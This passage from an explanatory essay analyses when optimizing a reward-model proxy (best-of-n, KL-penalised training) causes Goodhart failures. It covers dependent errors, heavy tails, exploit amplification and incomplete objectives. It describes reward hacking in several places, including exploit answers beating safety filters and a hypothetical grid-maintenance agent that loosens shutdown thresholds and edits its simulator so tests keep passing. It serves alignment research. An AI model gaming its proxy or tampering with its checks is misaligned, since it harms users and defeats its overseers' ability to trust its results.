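Apart from the tiny-KL construction and the last row of that table, everything so far has assumed that the error is independent of V. Leo Gao, who led the reward-model study with up to 60,000 draws per question, commented on Thomas and Kwa's post that he thought dependence was much more likely than heavy tails to cause catastrophic Goodhart. Another reader gave the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but indicate nothing in a world with far more artificial faces than people. The post had imagined sampling random plans for AI alignment and keeping those that human judges rate highly. The same reader pointed out that a superhumanly manipulative plan would not add random noise to the judges' ratings, because the manipulation itself produces the high rating. Thomas and Kwa had listed independence among their model's unrealistic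 assumptions.

A small change to the earlier example makes hard selection far worse than picking at random, even though the errors have no heavy tail. Good and worthless candidates are still equally common, and the errors are still normal with mean zero. But errors on worthless candidates now have a standard deviation of 1.5, while errors on good ones keep a standard deviation of 1. At a score of 2, 69 percent of candidates are good. At a score of 5, only 12 percent are, and at 10 almost none are, compared with 50 percent when picking at random.

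Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this kind of case as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores are normal, the set with the larger spread wins eventually, even if its average is lower. They estimate that the incorrect answers catch up at around

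$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

draws, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. In the example this gives about 7 draws. If the worthless candidates' errors had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1.5, it would give about 5 × 10²¹. So whether a dependence of this kind matters in practice comes down to its size.

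Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the proxy is more accurate than in a case where hard selection works. V is standard normal in both cases. In the case that works, the error is normal with variance 4 for every candidate, so the average V at a given score is one fifth of that score and grows without limit. The counterexample removes the error for candidates with V below −1 or above 1 and leaves it unchanged for the rest. At every value of V, the error is still light-tailed and averages zero.

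| Score | Average V, same error for all | Average V, error only for V between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.96 |

The more accurate proxy does better at a score of 2, where many of the candidates actually have V = 2. Above that, nearly all the high scorers are mediocre candidates with lucky errors, because excellent candidates can no longer get a lucky error and almost none has a V of 5 or 10. The original success under light-tailed error therefore depended on errors raising the scores of excellent candidates as much as those of mediocre ones.

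Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average V in this example as 0, which would mean the whole gain vanishes. The correct limit is 1, because the error is normally distributed when V is between −1 and 1, and under normal error the hardest selection pushes a bounded V to the top of its range. The counterexample still shows that the gain can stop growing, since average V stays near 1 where it would otherwise have grown without limit, but selection here remains better than picking at random.

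Gui and colleagues proved that if V is bounded and the error is normal with a spread that depends on V, then as selection gets harder, the selected candidate's V approaches whichever value has the widest error. Selection therefore gains nothing in the limit if average candidates have the widest error, and it ends at the worst V if the worst candidates do. The researchers also simulated six settings in which the error shrank as V rose. In four of them, the selected candidate's V clearly declined within 512 draws, in the worst case to below the average of random selection. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked about 83 percent of pairs correctly.

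When V is unbounded, harder selection can lower average V without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show this with an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but has a thicker tail the worse V is. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the proof appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, reaches the same result more simply, with an error that is large and equally likely to be positive or negative on bad candidates, and grows very quickly as V gets worse. In both cases the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, so a check for bias alone would miss the problem.

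### What tails do real reward models have?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Both are small and old by current standards. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's texts are the more relevant test because the base models used in practice don't produce random tokens.

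Sampling finds few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs directly, using a method developed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced this text 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million answers, and would gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model could have made the same gain with a very small divergence.

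All of this evidence is about U, but the theorems depend on the tail of X. A light-tailed U usually means a light-tailed X, though a heavy-tailed V and a heavy-tailed X could in principle cancel. The search also covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The finding still matters for the disagreement about whether errors depend on V, because Gao and colleagues had seen V fall under strong optimization, which can't happen if errors are independent of V and light-tailed enough. Kwa and colleagues therefore concluded that the errors probably depend on V, although they allowed that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

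Later measurements also mostly suggest that reward-model scores have light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The top fifth of the scores fitted the tail of a normal distribution almost perfectly, and they report the same pattern for nine other partial answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts to adjust how cautiously to select, and found everything from light to heavy. But they measure rewards from 0 to 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. In the theorems, heavy-tailed error means rare, enormous values, which is nearly the opposite, so their result isn't evidence of it.

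None of these measurements can detect dependence, since every score in the example with unequal spreads came from a normal distribution. Detecting it requires labels for V among the top-scoring answers. Gui and colleagues used such labels in 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Harder selection rarely hurt, and did so only in code generation. But they used 32 answers per question, so their data don't cover answers much rarer than one in 32.

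## In what sense does stronger selection approach the worst case?

An answer that a language model writes once in ten thousand attempts almost never appears in 32 attempts but nearly always appears in 100,000. The argument that strong optimization resembles an adversary starts from this arithmetic. In 2018 Garrabrant gave two examples of how optimization amplifies small probabilities and small differences.

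One example uses a million random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 percent also includes numbers below −4.) But about 32 of the million should exceed 4. The chance that none does is less than one in 50 trillion, so the largest number is almost certainly above 4.

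The other example is a search that draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. The number 1 is slightly further from that point than 0 is. With ten draws, 51 percent of picks are above 0.499. With 1,000 draws, 93 percent are, and with a million, the pick is practically always above 0.499. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 barely affects a search through ten numbers, but it moves the result of a search through a million from near 1 to near 0.

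Garrabrant concluded that strong optimization calls for something like a mathematician's precision. A claim that holds in 99.99 percent of cases can be treated as true for most practical purposes, but an optimizer may end up in the other 0.01 percent. Garrabrant asked for a much deeper understanding of how an AI system works, not for certainty that it is safe.

Neither example involves a proxy that differs from a goal. How the proxy ranks rare candidates determines whether selection finds harmful ones.

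### How much likelier can a rare answer become?

Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. If harm is never negative, the expected harm from best-of-n is therefore at most n times the expected harm from a single draw.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

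$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

An exploit with base rate p that outscores everything else has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1 − p, so best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. While np is small, this is almost exactly np, the upper limit, because best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n. The table shows how often best-of-n returns an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, depending on the exploit's rank.

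| n | Outscores everything else | Outscores 99% of answers | Harm unrelated to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0004% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | practically 0 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | practically 0 | 0.01% |

In the last column, harmful answers are spread evenly through the ranking, so selecting by score doesn't change how common they are. In the middle column, an exploit that scores very well, but not best, becomes more common at first and then disappears as the number of draws grows, because a large sample nearly always contains something that outscores it. With 100 draws, selection makes only the top 4.5 percent of answers by score more likely, and with 10,000 draws, only the top 0.09 percent. All lower-scoring answers become rarer, including harmful ones with fairly good proxy scores.

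The factor of n also determines how much testing a guarantee requires. If a developer checks 3,000 typical answers and finds no exploit, they can be 95 percent confident that the base rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The exploit rate is then below 1 percent for users who get the best of 10 answers, but the same test rules out nothing for users who get the best of 1,000. To keep the same guarantee as n grows, the developer has to check proportionally more answers.

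But losing the guarantee doesn't mean that harm increases. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured the change in harm in a system that discards answers a safety filter flags as unsafe, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. They used 714 test prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests and drew up to 256 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A separate classifier, which played no part in the selection, stood in for true safety. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with one draw to 13.4 percent with 256 draws and a reward model called Beaver, an increase of about half. The factor of n would have permitted any rate up to 100 percent.

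The researchers then replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the answers, the filter and the safety labels the same. The unsafe share now fell to 6.8 percent at 256 draws. With either reward model, 1.6 percent of the returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. The difference came from cases where an unsafe answer outscored the best safe one, which made up 11.7 percent of returned answers with Beaver and 5.3 percent with Skywork. The two reward models ranked the same unsafe answers differently, and this alone determined whether more selection increased or reduced harm. The fall with Skywork covers only 256 draws, though, and an exploit with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would rarely appear in a sample of that size.

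### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model gives a 1 to the exploit in the first column of the table, which deserves a 0, but scores every other answer correctly. Its mean squared error is then only 0.0001, and it ranks about 2 in 10,000 pairs of typical answers incorrectly. Yet best-of-10,000 usually returns the exploit.

Making the exploit rarer reduces the average error, but it only delays the failure until more answers are drawn. If a fraction ε of answers are exploits, about 3/ε draws give a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Wachi and colleagues proved that the average errors of both the filter and the reward model can be arbitrarily small while best-of-n still ends up choosing unsafe answers.

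The √(n·ε²) term in Huang and colleagues' upper bound, where ε² is the mean squared error, reflects a loss that can actually occur. They construct problems in which best-of-n falls short by about this much, up to logarithmic factors. They chose these problems to be difficult, so a typical reward model may do much better, but knowing only the average error isn't enough to rule them out.

They also prove a lower bound for every method that selects answers using the reward model. For each such method, there are problems where it does worse than some good policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). C describes how well the base model covers the good policy's answers. It is the average, over those answers, of the good policy's probability of writing the answer divided by the base model's. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 16, the shortfall is at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some loss is therefore unavoidable when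 the reward model is imperfect, but the bound doesn't grow with the number of draws, n, and the loss doesn't have to either.

Sriraman and Block prefer their pairwise measure, partly because doubling every score changes the mean squared error without changing which answer wins. If the pairwise error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is as good as any method at producing answers that beat the base model's. Large n is still a problem under their measure, as in the example of the exploit that affects only 2 comparisons in 10,000. A small pairwise error also doesn't guarantee a small loss in average V, because a few wrong comparisons can involve very large differences in V.

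*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar bound for training. The bound depends on the average error over the answers that people have labelled and on a coverage factor, which is large when the optimized model often writes answers that are rare among the labelled ones. If rewards are bounded, the average error is bounded too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The paper proposes choosing answers for labelling that cover what the model is likely to write after optimization. This makes better use of the labels than checking more typical answers.

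### The same argument in nats

Training has no n, so the corresponding limit uses the KL divergence. Suppose the error X averages zero under the base distribution and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More precisely, the logarithm of the average of exp(tX) is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Then after a shift of K nats, the average error is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

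Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives this bound for rewards, but it applies to any quantity with such tails, including the error. Aouad and colleagues use a short proof of the same kind for the gain in true reward. It starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any function f and any new distribution P that is K nats from the base distribution Q:

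$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Setting f = tX and dividing by t gives an average error of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, the limit is 2.7 at 3.6 nats (the KL divergence of best-of-100), 4.5 at 10 nats and 10 at 50 nats. Doubling the average error therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound adds a term proportional to K, so the error can grow much faster.

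When X is normal, an adversary who cares only about making the error large can reach the limit exactly, by shifting the whole distribution of errors upwards. Let V and X be independent and normal, each with variance 1, and allow 10 nats. The best policy for U raises the average score by 6.3, with V and the error each contributing about 3.2. The adversary could raise the error by 4.5, so optimizing the proxy produces 71 percent as much error as deliberately seeking it. If the error has nine times the variance of V, the figure is 95 percent. Even then, the average V rises by 1.4, so an optimizer can produce nearly as much error as an adversary and still improve the outcome.

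A limit on KL divergence restricts rare exploits much less than a limit on n does. If an exploit has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, best-of-100 returns it at most 1 percent of the time. A trained model with the same KL divergence, 3.6 nats, could use that exploit 47 percent of the time and leave its other answers in their original proportions. If the exploit outscored everything else and all other answers had the same score, this model would have the highest average proxy score possible within 3.6 nats. Using the exploit every time would require only 9.2 nats.

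The KL divergence can also stay level just before a search finds something new. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible outputs. The best-scoring output has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats after a few dozen draws, because by then selection almost always returns the best of the four common outputs. It rises again, eventually to 9.2 nats, as larger samples include the rare one. Someone watching the KL divergence after 100 draws could wrongly conclude that further draws would change nothing.

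### What would a limit on every error guarantee?

The picture changes completely if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any candidate. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest V. Then

$$V(a) \ge U(a) - \varepsilon \ge U(b) - \varepsilon \ge V(b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the proxy's error never exceeds ε, the chosen candidate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many candidates there are. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and no error exceeds 0.05, even an exhaustive search picks a candidate at most 0.1 worse than the best.

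Mroueh also calculates how far best-of-n can move the distribution of answers, which gives a tighter limit on how much selection can lower average V compared with no selection. With errors of at most ε in either direction, average V can fall by at most 0.5ε at n = 2 and 1.9ε at n = 100. As n grows, this limit approaches 2ε from below.

The uniform limit also changes what follows from Garrabrant's second example. Suppose the goal is to choose a number between 0 and 1 that is far from 0.501, while the proxy measures the distance from 0.499. The two distances never differ by more than 0.002. A strong search picks a number near 1 when the best choice was near 0, but the loss is only about 0.002, because 1 is 0.499 away from 0.501 and 0 is 0.501 away. A sudden change in which candidate wins is therefore not dangerous by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the designer also cares about something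 that V leaves out, such as which end of the range the number is at.

Sampling can't establish a uniform limit on the error of a reward model that scores free text, because a single untested answer could exceed the limit. A developer who finds no error above 0.05 in a million answers has learned that larger errors are rare, but selecting the best of n answers can make them up to n times as likely. A uniform limit is also useless if it is too loose. If V runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the possible loss of 2ε covers the whole scale.

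### When does the winner have nearly the largest error?

The arguments so far show only that a guarantee can fail. Under one further condition, we can prove that the winning candidate has a very large error.

Suppose V differs by at most R between any two candidates. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the largest error. Since a scores at least as high as b, V(a) + X(a) ≥ V(b) + X(b), and therefore

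$$X(a) \ge X(b) - \bigl(V(a) - V(b)\bigr) \ge X(b) - R.$$

So the winner's error is within R of the largest error available. The proof requires no assumptions about probabilities or about whether errors depend on V. If the candidates are the n answers in a sample, the largest error available is the largest in that sample.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the largest error relative to R. If the largest error is 10R, the winner's error is at least 90 percent as large. If the largest error is smaller than R, the argument doesn't show that the winner's error is positive. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and R = 1. The largest error among 1,000 draws averages 3.2, so the winner's error averages at least 2.2. Among a million draws, the largest error averages 4.9 and the winner's error averages at least 3.9. With R = 6, the argument wouldn't show that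 the winner's error is positive until the sample contained an error above 6, which takes about a billion draws.

The argument is strongest for proxies without an upper limit. In one experiment by Kwa and colleagues, the proxy score passed a billion because the model kept writing "the", so almost all of that score had to be error, whatever the text was worth. The argument doesn't work when U and V both run from 0 to 1, because then no error can exceed R. A worthless answer with a perfect proxy score can still be selected, but this argument doesn't show that it will be.

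Wachi and colleagues prove that if V has a limited range among the answers that pass the filter, and errors have normal-like tails with a wider spread on the unsafe ones, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 100 percent as the number of draws grows. The proof relies on the same comparison between a fixed range of V and a growing error, and the result resembles Yano and colleagues' analysis of selection between correct and incorrect answers.

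Their simulation shows how many draws this can take. Of all candidates, 39 percent are safe and pass the filter, 1 percent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe candidates have V = 0.8 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe ones have V = 0.2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. A sample of 8,192 contains about 82 unsafe candidates that pass, and the best of them scores about 2.6, while the best of roughly 3,200 safe ones scores about 1.5. Best-of-n then picks an unsafe candidate 99.96 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a single draw, and average V falls from 0.79 to 0.20. The researchers chose the fivefold difference in spread, so the simulation illustrates the theorem and is not an estimate for real systems.

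A KL penalty delays this kind of takeover. If all other answers have equal scores, a lead of L points multiplies an exploit's odds by exp(L/β), so an exploit with base rate p becomes as common as all other answers combined once its lead reaches about β·log(1/p). For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that lead is 9.2 points at β = 1 but 0.92 points at β = 0.1. An exploit with a modest lead can therefore stay rare under a strong penalty and become the model's main behaviour under a weaker one.

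The largest-error argument implies that the winner is badly overrated, but it barely constrains the winner's V, which could be anywhere in the range R that contains every candidate's V. In the earlier example with equal numbers of good and worthless candidates and standard normal errors, the winner of a million draws has an error within 1 point of the largest in the sample, yet it is a good candidate about 99 percent of the time.

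### Do rare flaws matter if nobody is looking for them?

One reader of Garrabrant's argument objected that optimization doesn't make every strange case important. A rare pathological case matters only if it is an optimal solution or if ignoring it leaves an algorithm open to exploitation, and whether either is true depends on the problem. Rocket engineers, for example, can ignore gravitational waves however hard they search for a good design.

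An error in a proxy can itself make a candidate optimal. Selecting for high scores favors overrated candidates, even if the optimizer isn't looking for flaws. This applies only to errors that raise the score. If a reward model wrongly gives a zero to one excellent answer in a hundred, best-of-n returns another excellent answer, and the user loses very little. If it wrongly gives full marks to one worthless answer in a hundred, almost any large sample will contain such an answer, and best-of-n may return it. Measures that treat the two mistakes as equally serious, such as mean squared error, are therefore poor predictors of what selection will do.

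The objection is still right that someone has to show, for each proxy, that the errors are large enough to matter. The experiment with Beaver and Skywork supports this, because the same unsafe answers became more of a problem under one reward model and less of one under the other. The general argument explains why a particular kind of flaw grows with selection, but a given proxy has to be measured to find out whether it has that flaw.

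Another reader compared the problem with computer security, where almost nothing useful is provably secure and the practical aim is to make the probability of failure extremely small, perhaps 10⁻¹⁶. That would be more than enough for best-of-n, because a million draws would have only a 1 in 10 billion chance of including an exploit with that base rate.

However, this calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose an exploit needs ten unusual features, each appearing independently in one answer in ten. Its base rate is 1 in 10 billion, so best-of-n would need billions of draws to have a good chance of finding it. But if each feature raises the score a little, a search that redraws one feature at a time, and keeps it once the score rises, needs about ten attempts per feature, or about 100 in total. People at MIRI have made a similar point about computer intruders, who may combine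 a dozen flaws that are harmless separately.

Wachi and colleagues exclude such searches from their theorems. They expect that methods that steer toward high scores, such as tree search or repeated self-revision, could amplify errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not measured by how much. How quickly a step-by-step search finds an exploit depends on whether the proxy also rewards partial versions of it. If each of the ten features lowered the score until all ten were present, the search would lose its advantage. Gradient descent, which changes a model in many small steps, is also not subject to the factor of n.

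## How bad is the result of optimizing the wrong objective?

An optimizer can produce a bad outcome without producing the worst possible one, so the claim that hard optimization ends in the worst possible outcome needs separate evidence. Suppose again that someone asks a language model how to treat a burn and sees only the top-scoring answer. That answer can fall short at four levels of severity.

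| Result | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Less gain than hoped | Good advice, but not as good as its score suggests |
| No gain over the base distribution | Advice about as good as a single unselected answer |
| Unrelated to what people want | The word "the", repeated for a page |
| What a malicious optimizer would choose | Convincing advice that makes the burn as bad as possible |

A page of the word "the" is useless as medical advice, but it doesn't hurt anyone who can ask a nurse instead, whereas convincing bad advice does. An argument that optimization produces useless output doesn't automatically show that it produces harmful output.

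### Independent error has a floor

If the error X is independent of V, selecting for a high score cannot push the average V below what it was before selection. Suppose a candidate passes if it scores at least t. Every candidate draws X from the same distribution, and a candidate with a higher V can pass with a lower X, so it is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower V.

Let g(v) be the chance that a candidate with goal value v passes. The average among those that pass is

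$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V g(V)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(V)]} = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V, g(V))}{\mathbb{E}[g(V)]}.$$

The covariance can't be negative. If we draw two candidates at random, the one with the higher V has at least as high a g, so (v₁ − v₂)(g(v₁) − g(v₂)) is never negative. The covariance is half the average of this product.

The same argument covers best-of-n and the KL penalty, because both multiply a candidate's probability by a factor that grows with its score. It also holds for any tail of the error distribution. Heavy-tailed error can cancel the whole gain from selection, but it can't turn it into a loss.

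The floor applies to the average over all candidates that pass, so candidates with one particular score can still average below it. In the earlier example with errors of +10 or −10, a candidate scoring exactly 9.5 almost certainly has a V of −0.5, which is below the base average of 0. But the average V of all candidates scoring 9.5 or more is about 0.5.

The floor relies on the error being independent of V, which is its weak point because the errors of real reward models probably depend on V, as Kwa and colleagues concluded. The floor therefore doesn't show that optimizing a reward model is safe, but anyone who argues that the result will be worse than no selection has to explain how the error depends on the goal.

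### No gain compared with what?

The reader who objected that Thomas and Kwa's "catastrophic Goodhart" is not a catastrophe also worried that the name could backfire, because someone at an AI company might notice that even the theorem's bad case leaves V where it started and conclude that there was no reason to hold back.

The authors replied that the reader was picturing a harmless base distribution, in which an agent that acts at random achieves nothing and everyone else carries on with their lives. They suggested that, for a system that can do almost anything, the base might be better thought of as putting the world irreversibly into a random state. Returning to that average would then be a global catastrophe.

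The complaint about the name seems fair, because the theorem doesn't imply that the base average is bad. But as the reply points out, the theorem doesn't imply that it is good either. A floor at the base average is reassuring if the base distribution consists of ordinary chatbot answers, but not at all if it consists of arbitrary arrangements of matter. In the second case, a result no better than the average would be unrelated to what people want.

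### What happens to the things the proxy leaves out

The authors also said they had not tried to model an optimizer that takes resources away from things people value, since earlier work had done so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several features that people care about. More of any feature is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The proxy rewards only some of the features.

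Suppose a video site has two features, watch time a and its users' well-being b, and let V = a + b. Well-being can be at most 10 − a²/10, so each extra unit of watch time lowers this limit by more than the last. The designers can only measure watch time, so they set U = a.

| Watch time a | Highest possible well-being b | V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
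| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

Optimizing watch time helps until a = 5 and then does damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the search converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If well-being were still above its minimum, the site could sacrifice a little more of it to free resources for watch time, so the search would not have converged.

How bad the result is depends on how low well-being can fall. If it cannot fall below 0, the search stops with V = 10, slightly worse than at the start. If it can fall to −80, the search stops with V = −50. That is still better than the worst available result, V = −80, which an adversary would reach by also reducing watch time to zero.

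Their main theorem gives the condition under which optimizing every incomplete proxy can push V below any given level, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of V, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set.) Diminishing returns and increasingly steep tradeoffs between features both make this condition more likely to hold. Without them, the damage can disappear. For example, if each added unit of watch time always reduced well-being by exactly one unit, the search would still drive well-being to its minimum, but V would never change.

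Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender that has four features: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. V is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two features the proxy includes, V eventually falls below its starting level. The numbers are invented, so the example is not evidence about real recommenders.

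#### Are trade-offs really like this?

Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post found the main result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because in the model, raising one feature always uses up resources that the others need. In real life, the reader pointed out, the things we care about often support each other, although at the limit of what is possible, gaining on one feature does mean losing on another.

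Suppose we change the example so that unhappy users leave the site, which limits watch time to at most b(10 − b). Maximizing watch time now gives b = 5, where watch time is 25 and V is 30, close to the best possible V of 30.25. The proxy still leaves out well-being completely, but maximizing watch time now requires preserving some of it.

This protection lasts only while the optimizer depends on the omitted feature. If the site could hold unhappy users' attention, the original trade-off would return. So the theorem seems more plausible for systems powerful enough to replace whatever they currently depend on than for systems that still need cooperative people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an incomplete objective is not unsafe in itself, because the danger also depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

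The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. At the starting point, an extra unit of watch time reduces well-being by about 0.4 units, so it is worth having. At a = 5, it reduces well-being by a full unit. A designer who rewarded watch time up to that point and then changed the objective would get the best result in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated changes like this can keep improving V if the agent doesn't waste resources and people can react before it has changed the world very much.

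#### Mentioning everything is not enough

An objective can also be wrong because it weighs features incorrectly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that reward every feature people care about but give them the wrong weights. In the video example, a proxy of 2a + b counts watch time double. Its best point is a = 10, where V is 10, again slightly below the start. A proxy that counts watch time six times as much is highest at a = 30, if well-being can fall that far, which is the same point a proxy that ignored well-being would select.

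They prove that an optimizer with such a proxy always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can improve unless another gets worse. But for every point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads there, so the damage depends on how bad the frontier's worst point is. A restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction could end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. V can reach its actual minimum only if the frontier contains the worst feasible state, and the researchers call the shapes that allow this "not terribly natural".

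### How many bits does a safe objective need?

In these models the designers know which features matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) instead examines how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

In this setting, a designer writes down a proxy once, before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy (a complete plan of action) with the highest expected proxy score. An outcome is a whole history, such as everything that happens to a power grid over several years. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

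The authors compare the agent with two uninformed alternatives. A policy chosen without any knowledge is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and stay there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective is much more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the levels these two achieve.

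Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that the proxy must carry about the true goal to stay above the threshold:

$$I(V; U) \ge \frac{1}{p} \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(v^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar v)\bigr).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the goal and the proxy, which is also the least number of bits a fixed-length message would need to convey the proxy. Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q. The threshold is v†, and v̄ is half a standard deviation above the average performance of an agent with an unrelated objective. The highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome is p.

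#### The two factors

The KL factor is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Picking one safe outcome is no use if the agent cannot reach it, so the objective has to provide a safe choice for every situation.

The paper's simplest case shows why the two factors multiply. Each outcome is independently safe or unsafe, and the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will take the top-scoring outcome in that group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. Information the designer conveys about one group doesn't help with another, so the bits add up across groups.

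Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designer wants a safe result 90 percent of the time, and p is one in a million. The KL factor is then 8.5 bits, and the whole bound is 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte. Many photographs are larger than that, so the theorem alone doesn't make safe objectives impractical. The bound becomes prohibitive when the two factors are extreme, which Marklund and colleagues think they are for realistic agents.

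Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. If the proxy were based on the number of outages and the number of tests passed, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then modify the simulator so that it kept passing its tests. The designer could forbid both, but that would not rule out the failures that nobody had thought of.

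#### What if preferences follow patterns?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Knowing that a ten-hour blackout is terrible would then not help you predict how bad an eleven-hour one is. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, and generalizing from examples is most of what a reward model does. The authors acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards identical within a group and independent between groups. In this version, p is the chance that the agent can reach a given *group*.

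They argue that this doesn't help much, because if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and p stays tiny. That assumption is hard to accept for broad groups. A competent agent may well be able to guarantee that a power grid keeps the lights on and nobody gets hurt, even though no agent can guarantee one exact history of the grid. If even one group is almost always attainable, p is close to 1, and the bound in the numerical example falls from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits.

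The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the environment makes attainable. A later paper by the same authors notes that people evolved on Earth and want things it provides, such as oxygen, which counts against this assumption. The March result is therefore best read as showing that a fixed objective is hard to specify when preferences have little pattern and there is great uncertainty about what will be possible. It doesn't establish that real objectives need astronomical amounts of information.

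#### A little optimization can still help

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law". Its default policies are the ones that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence of its policy from an even mixture of these defaults. This is the RLHF formula with λ = 1/β, so a small λ means little optimization pressure.

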